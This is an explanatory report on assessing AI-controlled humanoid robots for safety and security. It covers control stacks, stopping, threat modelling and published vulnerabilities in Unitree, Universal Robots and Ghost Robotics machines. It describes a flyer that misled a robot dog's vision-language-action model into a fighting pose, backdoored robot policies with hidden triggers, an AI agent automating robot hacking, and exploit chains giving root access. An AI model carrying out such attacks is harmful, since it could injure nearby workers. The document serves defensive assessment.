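# Security and safety monitoring of AI-controlled robots in factories and public spaces

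## How an AI-controlled robot works and what keeps it safe

An AI-controlled robot gets at least some of its movements from a model trained on data. Most industrial robots use an older method, in which an engineer programs a sequence of positions and the arm repeats it. A trained model, called a robot policy, computes each movement from current sensor readings, so the robot can pick up a bin that is a hand's width from where it was yesterday. Manufacturers and laboratories run these policies on industrial arms, collaborative arms that share a workbench with people, four-legged robots and humanoids. Most of these robots work in factories and warehouses, and some work in public places.

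This flexibility makes a robot harder to approve. An engineer can list every position that a programmed arm will pass through, but not every movement that a policy may produce. The robot can move dangerously because a sensor, model or motor fails, or because someone breaks into its computers or puts something misleading in front of its cameras. Security and safety monitoring means anticipating these failures and attacks, watching for them while the robot runs, and stopping the robot in time.

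A 70 kg humanoid that moves bins in a warehouse while two people work beside it would have a control system similar to that of the Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid from a Chinese company. The G1 is unusually well documented. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took one apart and catalogued its hardware and software in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, and research groups that run their own controllers on the G1 publish the timings.

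### From camera image to motor current

When a worker tells the humanoid to put the grey bin on the shelf, the robot starts by sensing its surroundings and its own body. On the G1 in *iGPC* (2026), a depth camera delivers 30 images a second, and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, delivers 10 scans a second. The robot also tracks its joint angles and speeds, estimated motor torques, and the orientation and rotation of its torso. Roboticists call this sensing of the body proprioception.

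No single sensor measures everything needed for balance, such as how fast the torso is moving across the floor. A program called a state estimator estimates these quantities by combining the body readings. Mayoral-Vilches found one running as a separate service on the G1's main board, next to the manufacturer's motion controller. The board has an eight-core Rockchip RK3588 processor and runs a version of Linux adapted for real-time work. Unitree's documentation for the research edition describes two computers, PC1 and PC2. PC1 runs the company's motion control and is closed to customers, while developers may program PC2. The services on the RK3588 board fit the description of PC1. PC2, according to *FRoM-W1* (2026), is an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX, a small computer with a graphics processor.

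The policy then connects the instruction to the scene. In the newest robots, the policy is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides a VLA into a visual encoder that turns each image into numerical features, a language model that combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder that converts the result into robot commands. Formally, the policy is a probability distribution over the next action, given the instruction and all observations so far. Most VLAs learn this distribution by imitating recorded human demonstrations.

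A large model cannot do this fifty times a second, so each time it runs, it predicts a short series of future actions, called a chunk. In *Uni-VLaT* (2026), a chunk holds 40 steps and lasts 0.8 seconds. The software requests a new chunk about 0.4 seconds after the last one arrived and keeps playing the old one while it waits. It then skips the first steps of the new chunk, which are out of date by the time it arrives. The G1 therefore gets a new plan about two and a half times a second. In *CLIFT* (2026), the robot plays a 1.6-second chunk to its end before the model plans again. Safety engineers assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, so a worker could walk about two and a half metres towards the humanoid before any new image affected its plan. The worker's protection therefore has to come from something other than the VLA.

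In *CLIFT*, the VLA outputs target angles for the arms and hands, a walking velocity and a heading, which must still be converted into motor commands. A whole-body controller, itself a learned policy, turns them into targets for every joint while keeping the robot upright. It runs as a control loop, repeatedly measuring the robot's state, computing a correction and commanding the motors. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built such a controller at Nvidia and ran it on the G1's onboard Jetson at 50 Hz. Each pass through the network takes 1 to 2 milliseconds of the 20 available per cycle. The controller completed 123 of 124 test motions on the real robot and stayed upright when the team dropped an 11 kg object on it, although the team warns that it may lose balance under more extreme conditions.

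The joint targets then go to the motors. At each joint, a proportional-derivative (PD) controller computes a torque that acts like a spring with a shock absorber. The torque is one gain times the difference between the target and measured angles, minus a second gain times the joint's speed. In *InterMimicGen* (2026), the G1's onboard PD controllers run at 500 Hz. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a low-level controller built on Unitree's software kit runs at 200 Hz, so the rate depends on the software. The drive electronics then produce the torque by regulating the current in the motor windings. In *AthenaZero* (2026), Morgan and colleagues report that a two-armed research robot runs its current loop at 16 kHz and its position and velocity loops at 4 kHz.

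| Layer | Typical update rate | Where it runs on the G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR | 30 Hz and 10 Hz | Sensor units |
| State estimation | Controllers read the robot's state at about 50 Hz | Main board (PC1) |
| VLA or other instruction-following policy | About 2.5 Hz, played out at 50 Hz | Often a separate computer with a large graphics processor |
| Whole-body controller | 50 Hz | PC1 for Unitree's own; PC2 or a connected computer for researchers' |
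| Joint PD control | 200–500 Hz | Onboard low-level and joint controllers |
| Motor current | 16 kHz (AthenaZero) | Drive electronics |

Other makers divide the control stack differently for the same reason. *Helix*, from the American humanoid robot company Figure, splits control between models because large vision-language models are general but slow, while small control policies are fast but narrow. In *Introducing Helix 02*, a slow reasoning model sets goals, a second network issues joint targets at 200 Hz, and a third handles balance at 1 kHz. Figure writes that the balance network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. An assessor could have reviewed that code but has to rely on tests to check the network.

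A high update rate also does not guarantee that a controller is using current data. The G1 case study in *Physical AI* (2026) describes a controller that steers the robot through gaps and under low ceilings. In its first version, LiDAR data and robot-state messages shared one software pipeline, and the map reached the controller late. A controller that works from an old map can steer the robot to the wrong place. Relying on computers outside the robot adds to the risk. The larger language model in *FRoM-W1* runs on a workstation connected to the robot wirelessly, and in *iGPC* an external-class graphics processor takes about 18 of the 20 milliseconds available for each update at 50 Hz.

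### Middleware, wireless links and ways to command the robot

The programs in these layers exchange data through middleware, software that carries messages between programs. The G1 uses the Data Distribution Service (DDS), and developers can also reach the robot through ROS 2, a widely used open-source robotics framework that runs on top of DDS. Unitree describes DDS as a publish/subscribe system, in which a program publishes messages on a named channel and every program subscribed to that channel receives them. On the G1, one channel reports the state of the body and another drives all the body's joint motors. A program on a user's own computer can read the first and write to the second. This makes research easy, but it also lets anyone who can publish on the motor channel move the robot.

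The robot communicates over several links. The phone app finds it over Bluetooth, which also handles network setup and a security check. Video, audio, LiDAR data, motion status and control commands then travel over WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in web browsers. A third link uses MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol, to connect the robot to Unitree's cloud for fault reports, software updates and help setting up remote sessions. Unitree states that the G1 connects to the cloud only after the user authorises it. Mayoral-Vilches recorded connections that opened within seconds of start-up, with a status report set for every 300 seconds, and found no way to opt out. The two accounts may describe different software versions, so a buyer can find out how the delivered robot behaves only by recording its network traffic.

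People can command the robot through the app, a handheld remote control, speech or their own programs. Programs can control the robot at two levels, and the ROS 2 bridge by students at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) has a separate mode for each. The high-level mode accepts walking velocities and arm movements, and Unitree's locomotion software turns the velocities into steps. The low-level mode sends commands to individual joints, so the students' program must keep the robot balanced. The bridge also has an emergency mode. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* describes a G1 setup with an emergency stop bound to a button on the remote control.

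The SONIC controller accepts input from a keyboard, a gamepad, virtual-reality controllers or a stream from another computer. Luo and colleagues designed it so that every source fills the same data structure and the control loop treats them all alike. This design leaves control over who may give orders to another part of the system.

### Fixed arms, collaborative arms and balancing humanoids

Robot safety began with keeping people and robots apart. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, recounts the death of Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, in January 1979. Williams had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand when the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running struck him from behind. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over the fence around a robot, and the robot's arm killed him.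 Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but his colleagues did not know this.

The fence with an interlocked gate performs a safety function, meaning a function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by performance level (PL), from a to e, based on its probability of a dangerous failure per hour. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop that reaches PL e, the highest grade. The design's sensing, decision logic and two contactors (heavy-duty switches that disconnect the motors) together fail dangerously about 7 times in a billion hours.

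A collaborative arm works without a fence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) allows this in ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, under which the arm may stop when a person enters its space, follow a person's hand, slow down as people approach, or limit the force of a collision. Designers therefore plan for contact. When Morgan and colleagues swung a 1 kg pendulum at about 1.2 metres a second into a Franka FR3, a commercial collaborative arm, the force peaked at 208 newtons. With their own low-inertia arm, it peaked at 124 newtons.

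The last resort for both the fenced arm and the collaborative arm is to cut the power. The arm coasts or brakes to a halt, then stays put without energy or computation because its base is bolted down. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call such machines fail-passive, meaning that switching them off brings them to a safe state.

A standing humanoid has no such state. It has actively controlled stability, which the committee draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines as needing active control to remain balanced, with possible instability if power fails. Quadrupeds and balancing wheeled robots can also meet this definition. If someone cuts power to the bin-moving humanoid in mid-step, its knees give way and it may land on one of the two workers. If its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 480 joules, as much as a 10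 kg toolbox dropped from nearly five metres.

So the humanoid has to stop with its motors on and its balance controller working. To test how far ordinary safety engineering could ensure this, Ding and colleagues surrounded a G1 with a certified light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it), an emergency-stop button, and a safety-rated controller that radios the robot to halt. The robot's own stopping movement takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. They broke the communication link in twelve trials, and each time the G1 came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. Twelve trials with a small robot carrying a one-inch cube provide little evidence about its rate of failures per billion hours. The team couldn't calculate that rate either, because the certified part of the system ends where the robot receives the stop command. The onboard computer is ordinary commercial hardware, and the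 balancing policy has no established failure data.

A robot's posture also affects how it can stop. A robot on one foot usually has to finish its step before it can stand still. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the safe-stoppable envelope as the set of states from which a fallback controller can reliably bring the robot to rest. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) suggests that a controlled fall may be the better outcome when the robot is outside that set, for instance during a fast run or a sharp turn.

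Humanoid software includes protective checks. SONIC monitors joint speed, motor temperature and the freshness of its data, and on any stop it puts the joints into pure damping, with the spring term at zero. The joints then resist movement instead of going limp, but they don't hold a position, so a standing robot still sinks slowly to the floor. These checks run on the same computer as the policy they guard, so one crash can disable both. Ding and colleagues left their own LiDAR-based obstacle stop out of their safety argument because they had not established that it was independent or reliable.

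### Safety and security

Safety is protection from accidents, and security is protection from adversaries. A check can provide one without the other. Every motor command in SONIC carries a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the motor firmware recomputes before acting. If electrical noise flips a bit, the checksums don't match and the firmware does not execute the command. But an attacker can compute a matching checksum for a new command, because the calculation involves no secret. To keep the attacker out, the receiver needs proof of who sent the message, such as a cryptographic signature.

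Suppose the bin-moving humanoid lacks that proof on its motor channel, and the channel is reachable from the warehouse wireless network. An attacker takes over a poorly protected laptop on that network and sends joint targets while the robot is holding a bin between the two workers. The messages are well formed, so the drives convert them into current. One leg straightens, the torso pitches forward, and 70 kg of robot and its load fall on a worker's legs. Testing every component afterward would reveal no fault. The fix is to authenticate senders on the motor channel and keep that channel off the wireless network.

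The scenario is hypothetical. Mayoral-Vilches, who argues that security failures in robots can turn directly into safety incidents, quotes a survey that found no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid by 2025. But the scenario is worse on a humanoid than on a fixed arm because of how the humanoid stops. When a worker crosses the light curtain around a fenced arm, contactors disconnect the motors, and an attacker who controls the arm's software cannot prevent it. On the humanoid, the same light curtain sends a stop request to the robot's own computers, and the robot stops only if its software, which the attacker may already control, carries out the request.

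## Listing the hazards and the attackers

Either a failure or an attacker can block the humanoid's stop, so an assessor needs to cover accidents and attacks in one joint hazard and threat analysis. The assessor starts from the injuries to prevent, works back to the commands that could cause them, and then asks which failure or attacker could produce each command. Security engineers call the attacker half a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they can reach and what they want.

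### The robot and its workplace

Hazards depend on where people stand, so the assessor first specifies the robot, its task and the people nearby. In this invented example, a 70 kg humanoid, 1.7 metres tall, carries bins of up to 10 kg from a conveyor to a rack. Two workers sort parts at a bench beside the rack, with no fence between them and the robot. About once a minute the robot passes within a metre of them, close enough to fall on them.

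The robot has the same kind of computers, Bluetooth setup and cloud connection as the G1, and a VLA chooses its movements. It also joins the warehouse wireless network and takes spoken orders. A light curtain and an emergency-stop button at the bench send it stop requests by radio. Contractors and visitors walk through the building, and a technician services the robot twice a year.

### From an injury back to its causes

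The injuries that matter most here happen when the robot falls on a worker, its arm or bin hits a worker, or it traps a worker's hand against the rack. For each one, the assessor looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands or missing commands that lead to the injury in a particular situation. The term comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its users check whether a command could be missing, come in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or last too long or not long enough.

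A stop command can go wrong in several ways. It may not reach the robot's arms when a worker reaches into the rack. It may arrive a second late, by which time a walking worker is 1.6 metres closer. The robot may stop correctly but start again while the worker's hand is still in the rack. A stop that cuts motor power in mid-step makes the robot fall. An assessor therefore has to judge each command together with the robot's posture and the workers' positions.

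The next step is to list the causes. If the balance controller sends its corrections too late and the robot topples towards the bench, another program on the same computer might have taken up processor time by accident, or an attacker might have started one on purpose. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of humanoid security, cites an experiment in which delays of microseconds made the balance loop of a small research humanoid, the ROBOTIS OP3, miss its deadlines, and the robot fell. In either case, the robot needs a way to detect a missed deadline and respond to it.

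Faults and attacks sometimes need different defences. A gyroscope, which measures rotation, can drift as it ages. An attacker can also disturb one with sound at its resonant frequency, as researchers did to drones in another experiment that Surve and colleagues cite. A second gyroscope of the same model would probably expose the drift, because the two readings would disagree. It would protect much less against the sound, which can disturb both.

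### Why fault probabilities underrate an attacker

A classical risk assessment combines the severity of an injury with its probability. This works well for worn contactors and broken wires, because engineers have failure data for them and can often treat the failures as independent.

Suppose two checks each miss one dangerous command in 10,000, and the robot spends 1% of its time on one foot beside a worker. If all this is independent, one dangerous command in 10 billion gets past both checks while the robot is in that position (1/10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100). But an attacker with root access (full administrative control) to the computer that runs both checks can turn them off, watch the robot's camera feed and send the command when the robot lifts a foot beside the worker. All three probabilities then become 1, and the risk depends only on whether someone tries to get root access and succeeds.

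Moving the checks to a separate safety controller helps only if the attacker cannot change that controller too. *CVE-2020-10276* (GCVE, 2020) describes how default credentials on a controller from the sensor maker SICK could be used to disable safety features. A reliability calculation for that controller would not include this attack, because no part has failed.

Attacks can also hit many robots at once, while random faults are spread out over time. Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026) notes that when many devices share a flaw, the same attack can affect them all. A warehouse with twenty identical humanoids could lose control of all of them within a minute.

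Most warehouses may never meet an attacker who wants to injure someone, and an assessor who treated every possible attack as certain would never approve a robot. Since nobody has the data to calculate the probability of a malicious attack, the assessor can instead rank attacks by how many people could reach each entry point, what they would need to have or know, and which protections would still work after they got in.

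### Attackers by reach

Security analysts used to sort attackers by skill, but skill is becoming a weaker barrier. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue that generative AI can now automate attacks that once required deep knowledge of robot software. They tested an AI agent on consumer robots, including a lawnmower and a powered exoskeleton. The agent received only the product name and access to each robot, according to IOActive (2026), a security firm whose researcher contributed to the paper. Alias Robotics, which makes the agent, has a commercial interest in the finding. Still, an assessor would be unwise to count obscurity as a defence, and can establish an attacker's access more easily than their knowledge.

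**Attackers who come in through the cloud** can be anywhere and may reach every robot of a model at once. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer building his own remote control for a DJI robot vacuum, found that he could control 6,700 of them around the world. The cause was poor access control on the company's servers, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. Direct exposure to the internet gives similar reach. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents to a 2026 SANS Institute survey on industrial security named internet-reachable devices as an initial way in for attackers, up from 33% a year earlier.

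An attacker **on the plant network** could be an employee, a contractor, an intruder who has taken over a laptop, or someone who controls other software that gives the robot orders. In the SANS survey, 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to industrial control systems, and another 26% of respondents did not know whether theirs could. For the humanoid, the assessor has to ask whether the warehouse's scheduling software can do this, and should test the answer.

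An attacker **within radio range** of a robot may be as far away as the car park. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, August 2026) describes a way to gain root access to the research edition of Unitree's G1 humanoid, starting over Bluetooth.

**Attackers in view of the camera or within earshot** need no connection to the robot. At a Taiwanese security conference in 2026, the security company VicOne showed a robot dog whose VLA was trained to make a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman and a fighting pose at a picture of a boxer. iThome reported that the dog raised its fists when researchers put a flyer with large words about combat in front of the woman's picture. VicOne had trained the dog for the demonstration, so the result does not show how often a commercial robot would do the same. Attackers can also target microphones, sometimes from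 outside a building. Surve and colleagues cite researchers who used a laser to send voice commands through closed windows.

**Attackers with physical access.** A fenced robot has some physical protection, but a humanoid in an open aisle has little. A cleaner or visitor may need only a few unobserved minutes at a service port to tamper with it.

An attacker can tamper with a part, an update or a model in the supply chain, before it reaches the warehouse. One danger is a backdoor, which is behaviour hidden in a model during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Surve and colleagues cite a backdoored model that controlled a UR3e collaborative arm normally until it saw certain everyday objects.

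Attackers can also move from one position to another. A researcher extracted a digital certificate from a Shark robot vacuum and found that it let them command other Shark vacuums through the cloud, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Shark has since fixed the flaw. For the humanoid, the assessor should record where an attacker could start and what they could reach from there. For example, someone who buys a second-hand robot of the same model can take as long as they like to search it for secrets that also work on the warehouse's robot.

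### What a security score for a humanoid measures

Assessors can start from the catalogue by Surve and colleagues, who screened 530 papers, kept 89, and extracted 39 attacks and 35 defences. They sorted these into seven layers: physical parts, sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making, applications and the social interface (speech, gesture and people's trust in the robot). Many of the attacks come from experiments on cars, drones or industrial arms, and they argue that these would carry over to humanoids. The catalogue is therefore a good list of what to check, but whether each attack or defence works still needs testing on the actual robot.

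The authors also turned the catalogue into a score, which they calculate in four steps:

1. For each attack, multiply its likelihood by its impact, both from 0 to 1, to get a severity.
2. Set the severity to zero if the attack does not apply to the robot.
3. For each defence, multiply how well it can block the attack by how fully the maker has implemented it. Then combine the defences as if they worked independently. Coverage is 1 minus the product of the shares that each defence leaves open.
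4. Average the coverage over all attacks, weighted by severity, and express it as a percentage.

Suppose message authentication could block 75% of forged motor commands but the maker has implemented only half of it. Its effective coverage is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. An intrusion detector with a capability of 0.5, also half implemented, has an effective coverage of 0.25. Together they leave 0.625 × 0.75 = 0.47 of the attack open, so their combined coverage is 53%.

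Surve and colleagues scored three robots. Digit, a warehouse humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, got 79.5% (±3.2). The G1 EDU got 48.9% (±4.1), and Pepper, a social robot from SoftBank, got 39.9% (±2.8).

These numbers are less precise than they look. The authors worked from datasheets, official documentation and a standard deployment scenario, and did not attack the robots. They got the error ranges by randomly varying the inputs by up to 25% in 1,000 simulated runs. Random errors tend to cancel in an average over 39 attacks, which narrows the ranges. If a datasheet lists a defence that the maker ships switched off, the score is wrong, and the range does not account for that error.

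Step 3 also assumes independence, the same mistake as in the fault calculation. If authentication and intrusion detection run on one computer, an attacker with root access can disable both, and coverage against that attacker falls from 53% to zero.

An average can also hide an attack that the robot does not block. If 39 attacks were equally severe and a robot fully blocked 38 of them, it would score 97%, but the remaining attack would still succeed. Buyers could not have predicted from the G1 EDU's 48.9% score that someone in Bluetooth range could take it over, although the assessment did list unauthorised access to its programming interfaces among the robot's weaknesses.

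Surve and colleagues warn against ranking robots by the scores, because a simpler robot can score higher just by lacking features to attack. Their separate analysis of how an attack spreads between layers supports this. Digit had the best overall score, but its remaining risk was 0.113 on one path from data processing through decision-making to applications, compared with 0.078 on a path they give for Pepper. For the example humanoid, these paths are more useful than the overall score because they show the assessor where to put a barrier.

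### What the vulnerability databases count

Published flaws offer another kind of evidence. The Robotic Hacking Community, which runs events at the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of them on 2 December 2026. It covers robots, drones and the AI software that they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
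|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 flaws require touching the hardware. Another 229 presumably require some existing access to the machine, such as a user account. The database has only 255 robot-specific records, so the 79.1% mostly reflects drones and AI software, and the 65.5% is the better figure for the humanoid.

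Both percentages cover only the flaws that people looked for and reported. Researchers can examine software remotely and cheaply, while testing a hardware attack requires buying a robot and perhaps ruining it, so the eight hardware records are weak evidence that attackers will leave the hardware alone. A flyer that misleads a VLA may never get a record, because it exploits how the model learned to read images and there may be no line of code to correct.

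Experience at water utilities suggests that counting published flaws can be a poor way to predict which equipment attackers will target. The security company Securin found that the equipment maker Advantech had the most critical vulnerabilities in its investigation, but none were in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Unitronics, another maker, appeared in only two of the relevant advisories. Yet TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that attackers used default or missing passwords to take over 75 or more Unitronics controllers from November 2023 to January 2024. A robot maker with few published flaws may have a secure product or one that nobody has examined.

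The fix rate should be read with similar care. For AI software it is 90%, perhaps partly because open-source projects publish their repairs. A robot maker may fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce fixes too vaguely to check. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that researchers published a flaw in September 2025 because Unitree had stopped answering them. The company then said it had completed "the majority of the fixes", but an owner could not tell from this which flaws remained. So 49.8% does not measure the share of robot flaws that makers have fixed, still less the share that owners have patched. Factory control systems often stay in service for 10 to 15 years, and plants plan shutdowns days or weeks ahead, according to HeadTopics' *止められないロボットをどう守るのか？* ("How do you protect a robot you cannot stop?").

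VicOne, which sells robot security, helped build the database. Its *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* describes the community as vendor-neutral. VicOne's commercial interest is a reason to check the group's judgments of physical harm in the 81 records more closely than the simple counts, because those judgments are matters of opinion.

### Ranking the hazards of the example humanoid

The assessor can now put the injuries, failures and attackers in one table and rank them by how badly a worker could be hurt, how many people have the necessary access, and whether any protection would still work.

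| Rank | Unsafe control action | Likely injury | Failure that could cause it | Attacker who could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot ignores or delays a stop request | Any of the three | Software crash, lost radio link | Anyone who gains root access |
| 2 | Motor commands push the robot off balance | Fall onto a worker | Error in the motion software | Cloud, plant network or radio range |
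| 3 | A command cuts motor power in mid-step | Fall onto a worker | Drive fault, or stop logic that ignores posture | Plant network, radio range or hand on the hardware |
| 4 | Balance corrections use wrong or late data | Fall onto a worker | Sensor drift, overloaded computer | Someone running software on the robot, or aiming sound at its gyroscope |
| 5 | The policy moves an arm or bin into a worker | Blow or trapped hand | Worker hidden by a bin or unlike the training data | Someone who can place a pattern in the camera's view |
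| 6 | The robot obeys an order it should refuse | Blow or trapped hand | Misheard speech | Anyone in view or within earshot |
| 7 | A hidden trigger changes the policy's behaviour | Any of the three | None; the behaviour is deliberate | Supply chain |

Stop failures come first because a working stop limits the harm from the hazards in several other rows. Falls come next because the falling robot releases about 480 joules, compared with about 11 for a 10 kg bin swung at 1.5 metres a second. A small force can still break a finger or injure an eye, so the hazards in rows 5 and 6 need their own protection.

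The order depends on the site. Rows 5 and 6 would move up in a shopping centre, where hundreds of strangers pass the camera every hour. Row 2 moves down if the maker authenticates every motor command. Row 7 is last only because the attacker has to prepare long in advance, and a buyer who downloads a policy from an unknown source should rank it much higher.

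## Checking the wireless, network and cloud connections

An attacker who gains root access to the humanoid can block its stop, so the assessor starts with the connections that could give someone that access. A robot like the G1 has seven: Bluetooth set-up, services on the local network, middleware, the phone app, the cloud account, software updates and the data it sends out. Each needs a particular check, and researchers have found a commercial robot with that check missing or broken for each of the seven.

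Such flaws existed before today's humanoids. In 2017 Davide Quarta and colleagues analysed an industrial robot's controller and found hidden ways into its firmware (the software built into a device) and ways to bypass its login. Mayoral-Vilches cites their work as evidence that testing real machines finds flaws that abstract models miss.

### Bluetooth set-up

A new robot has no network connection, so its owner sends it the name and password of a Wi-Fi network from a phone over Bluetooth. The robot should check that the message comes from the owner and treat the name and password purely as text.

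Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre showed in September 2025 that an attacker could hack Unitree's robots using only a device within Bluetooth range. Their attack is called UniPwn. Unitree encrypted the set-up messages but built the same keys into every robot, and IEEE Spectrum reports that Makris had posted the keys online in July. The robots treated anyone with the keys as an authorised user. They then inserted the network name and password into a system command without screening them, so an attacker could add instructions that the robot would run with root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids, which share firmware. (CVE numbers identify published flaws.) The demonstration that Makris and Finisterre released only rebooted the robot.

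By the following summer, Unitree had replaced the shared keys with a separate key for each G1. Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, still gained root access to the research edition, the G1 EDU, in an attack called UniBLEed that he published on 27 August 2026. The robot sent its encrypted key to any nearby device that requested it. Only Unitree's cloud could decrypt the key, but it did so for anyone with a Unitree account, as Paganini explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). The key let Laflamme pass the identity check and make the robot join a Wi-Fi hotspot that he controlled. The set-up program that receives the Wi-Fi details did not check their length, so he could overwrite part of its memory with an oversized message and take over the computer.

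Laflamme took over the computer that runs the G1's motors, camera and speaker. He warns that an attacker with this access could switch off collision detection on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). He reproduced the flaws on four robots with firmware versions from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) ("Bugs in Unitree G1 EDU robots allow root access").

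A compromised G1 could also attack another in range. Laflamme's test with two robots in one room showed that the attack can spread, but not how fast it would spread through a warehouse where twenty robots move in and out of range of each other. According to The Hacker News, Unitree has since changed its cloud to release a robot's key only to an account tied to that robot, which breaks the sequence Laflamme demonstrated. An attacker who already has the key can still use it, so the assessor should ask whether a previous owner or service technician could have kept the robot's key, and whether the maker can replace it.

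### Services on the local network

Once the robot joins the warehouse network, it runs services that wait for other machines to connect. Each service should verify who is connecting before it does anything else, and the owner should be able to turn off any services the job does not need.

In May 2026, Universal Robots, a Danish maker of collaborative arms, disclosed a flaw in the Dashboard Server, which accepts commands from other machines. The server is part of PolyScope 5, the arms' operating software. The company's advisory, *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), explains that the server required no login and passed what it received to the operating system without screening it. An attacker who could reach the server could run their own commands on the arm's controller. The attack works only if the owner has enabled the server, and company firewalls typically block direct access from the internet. The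 advisory does not discuss the arm's speed and force limits, so an owner who relies on them to protect workers should ask whether they would still work if an attacker took over the controller.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, knew of no public exploitation of the flaw when it issued its own advisory. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026) states that attackers have used it. But as of 30 October, five months after Positive Technologies last updated its entry, the threat tracker OffSeq had found no evidence of this and no exploit code in the main public collections. The claim of real attacks therefore looks doubtful, though OffSeq cautions that missing evidence does not make a flaw safe.

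The PolyScope flaw scores 9.3 out of 10 on version 4 of CVSS, the standard severity scale, while VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth flaw at 7.7. The Bluetooth flaw scores lower partly because an attacker has to be nearby. That lowers the risk for equipment in a locked room, but the humanoid operates all day within radio range of contractors and visitors, so an assessor should not use the scores alone to decide which flaw to fix first.

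UniBLEed included a separate attack over the local network. The G1's chatbot accepts uploaded files as background knowledge, but it did not check where a file's name would place it on the disk. An attacker could therefore put a program in a folder that another service trusted, and that service would run it with root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) adds that a bridge between the robot's video-call link and its middleware required no authentication. A warehouse humanoid probably doesn't need a chatbot that accepts files, so operators could remove that service with little loss of function.

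Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) reports that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. If an emergency stop cuts motor power in mid-step, an attacker can use it to make a balancing robot fall and cause harm.

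### Middleware messages

The middleware should check who may publish on each channel. The hijacked-laptop attack on the bin-moving humanoid depends on the absence of that check.

In October 2025, Laflamme and a fellow researcher found a security flaw in the Go2, Unitree's robot dog, two days after their robot arrived. Owners can program the Go2 by joining ready-made blocks, and a middleware channel carried these programs to the component that runs them. Laflamme describes in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026) how any machine that could reach the middleware could publish code on the channel, which the robot then ran with root access.

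The attack failed on version 1.1.11 of the standard Go2 because that version no longer exposed the channels. They remained open on the EDU edition of the same version. Unitree's security team reproduced the flaw there, but Laflamme expects the company to leave it in place because buyers of that edition write their own programs for the robot. A company that buys a research edition for warehouse work may therefore get an open middleware channel as a feature and have to protect it in some other way.

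The Vision 60 had a similar gap. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), the robot runs ROS 2 without authentication by default, and its internal router gives a network address to any device plugged into one of its ports. An attacker could quickly attach a small Wi-Fi access point and then read the robot's data from a distance. The link to the operator's tablet had neither encryption nor authentication, so an attacker could record its traffic, imitate the tablet and send the robot any valid command. INCIBE rates the severity of that flaw at 9.2 out of 10.

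An open middleware channel can leak information as well as accept commands. In a short paper written with the discoverers of UniPwn, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 sent sound, video and LiDAR data over unencrypted channels. Anyone on the same part of the network could read this data without changing anything on the robot.

### The phone app

The maker does not control its customers' phones, so the robot has to check messages from the app as carefully as messages from an unknown sender. The app should also contain no secrets that would work on another customer's robot.

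When the middleware attack failed on the newer Go2, Laflamme found another route to the same component that day. Unitree's Android app stores ready-made block programs in a database on the phone. He altered one, and the robot ran it with root access. An attacker would need access to that database, or a way to get an owner to load a harmful program. The program can also stay on the robot until someone presses a button on the handheld remote control, so a worker could set it off without knowing about the attack.

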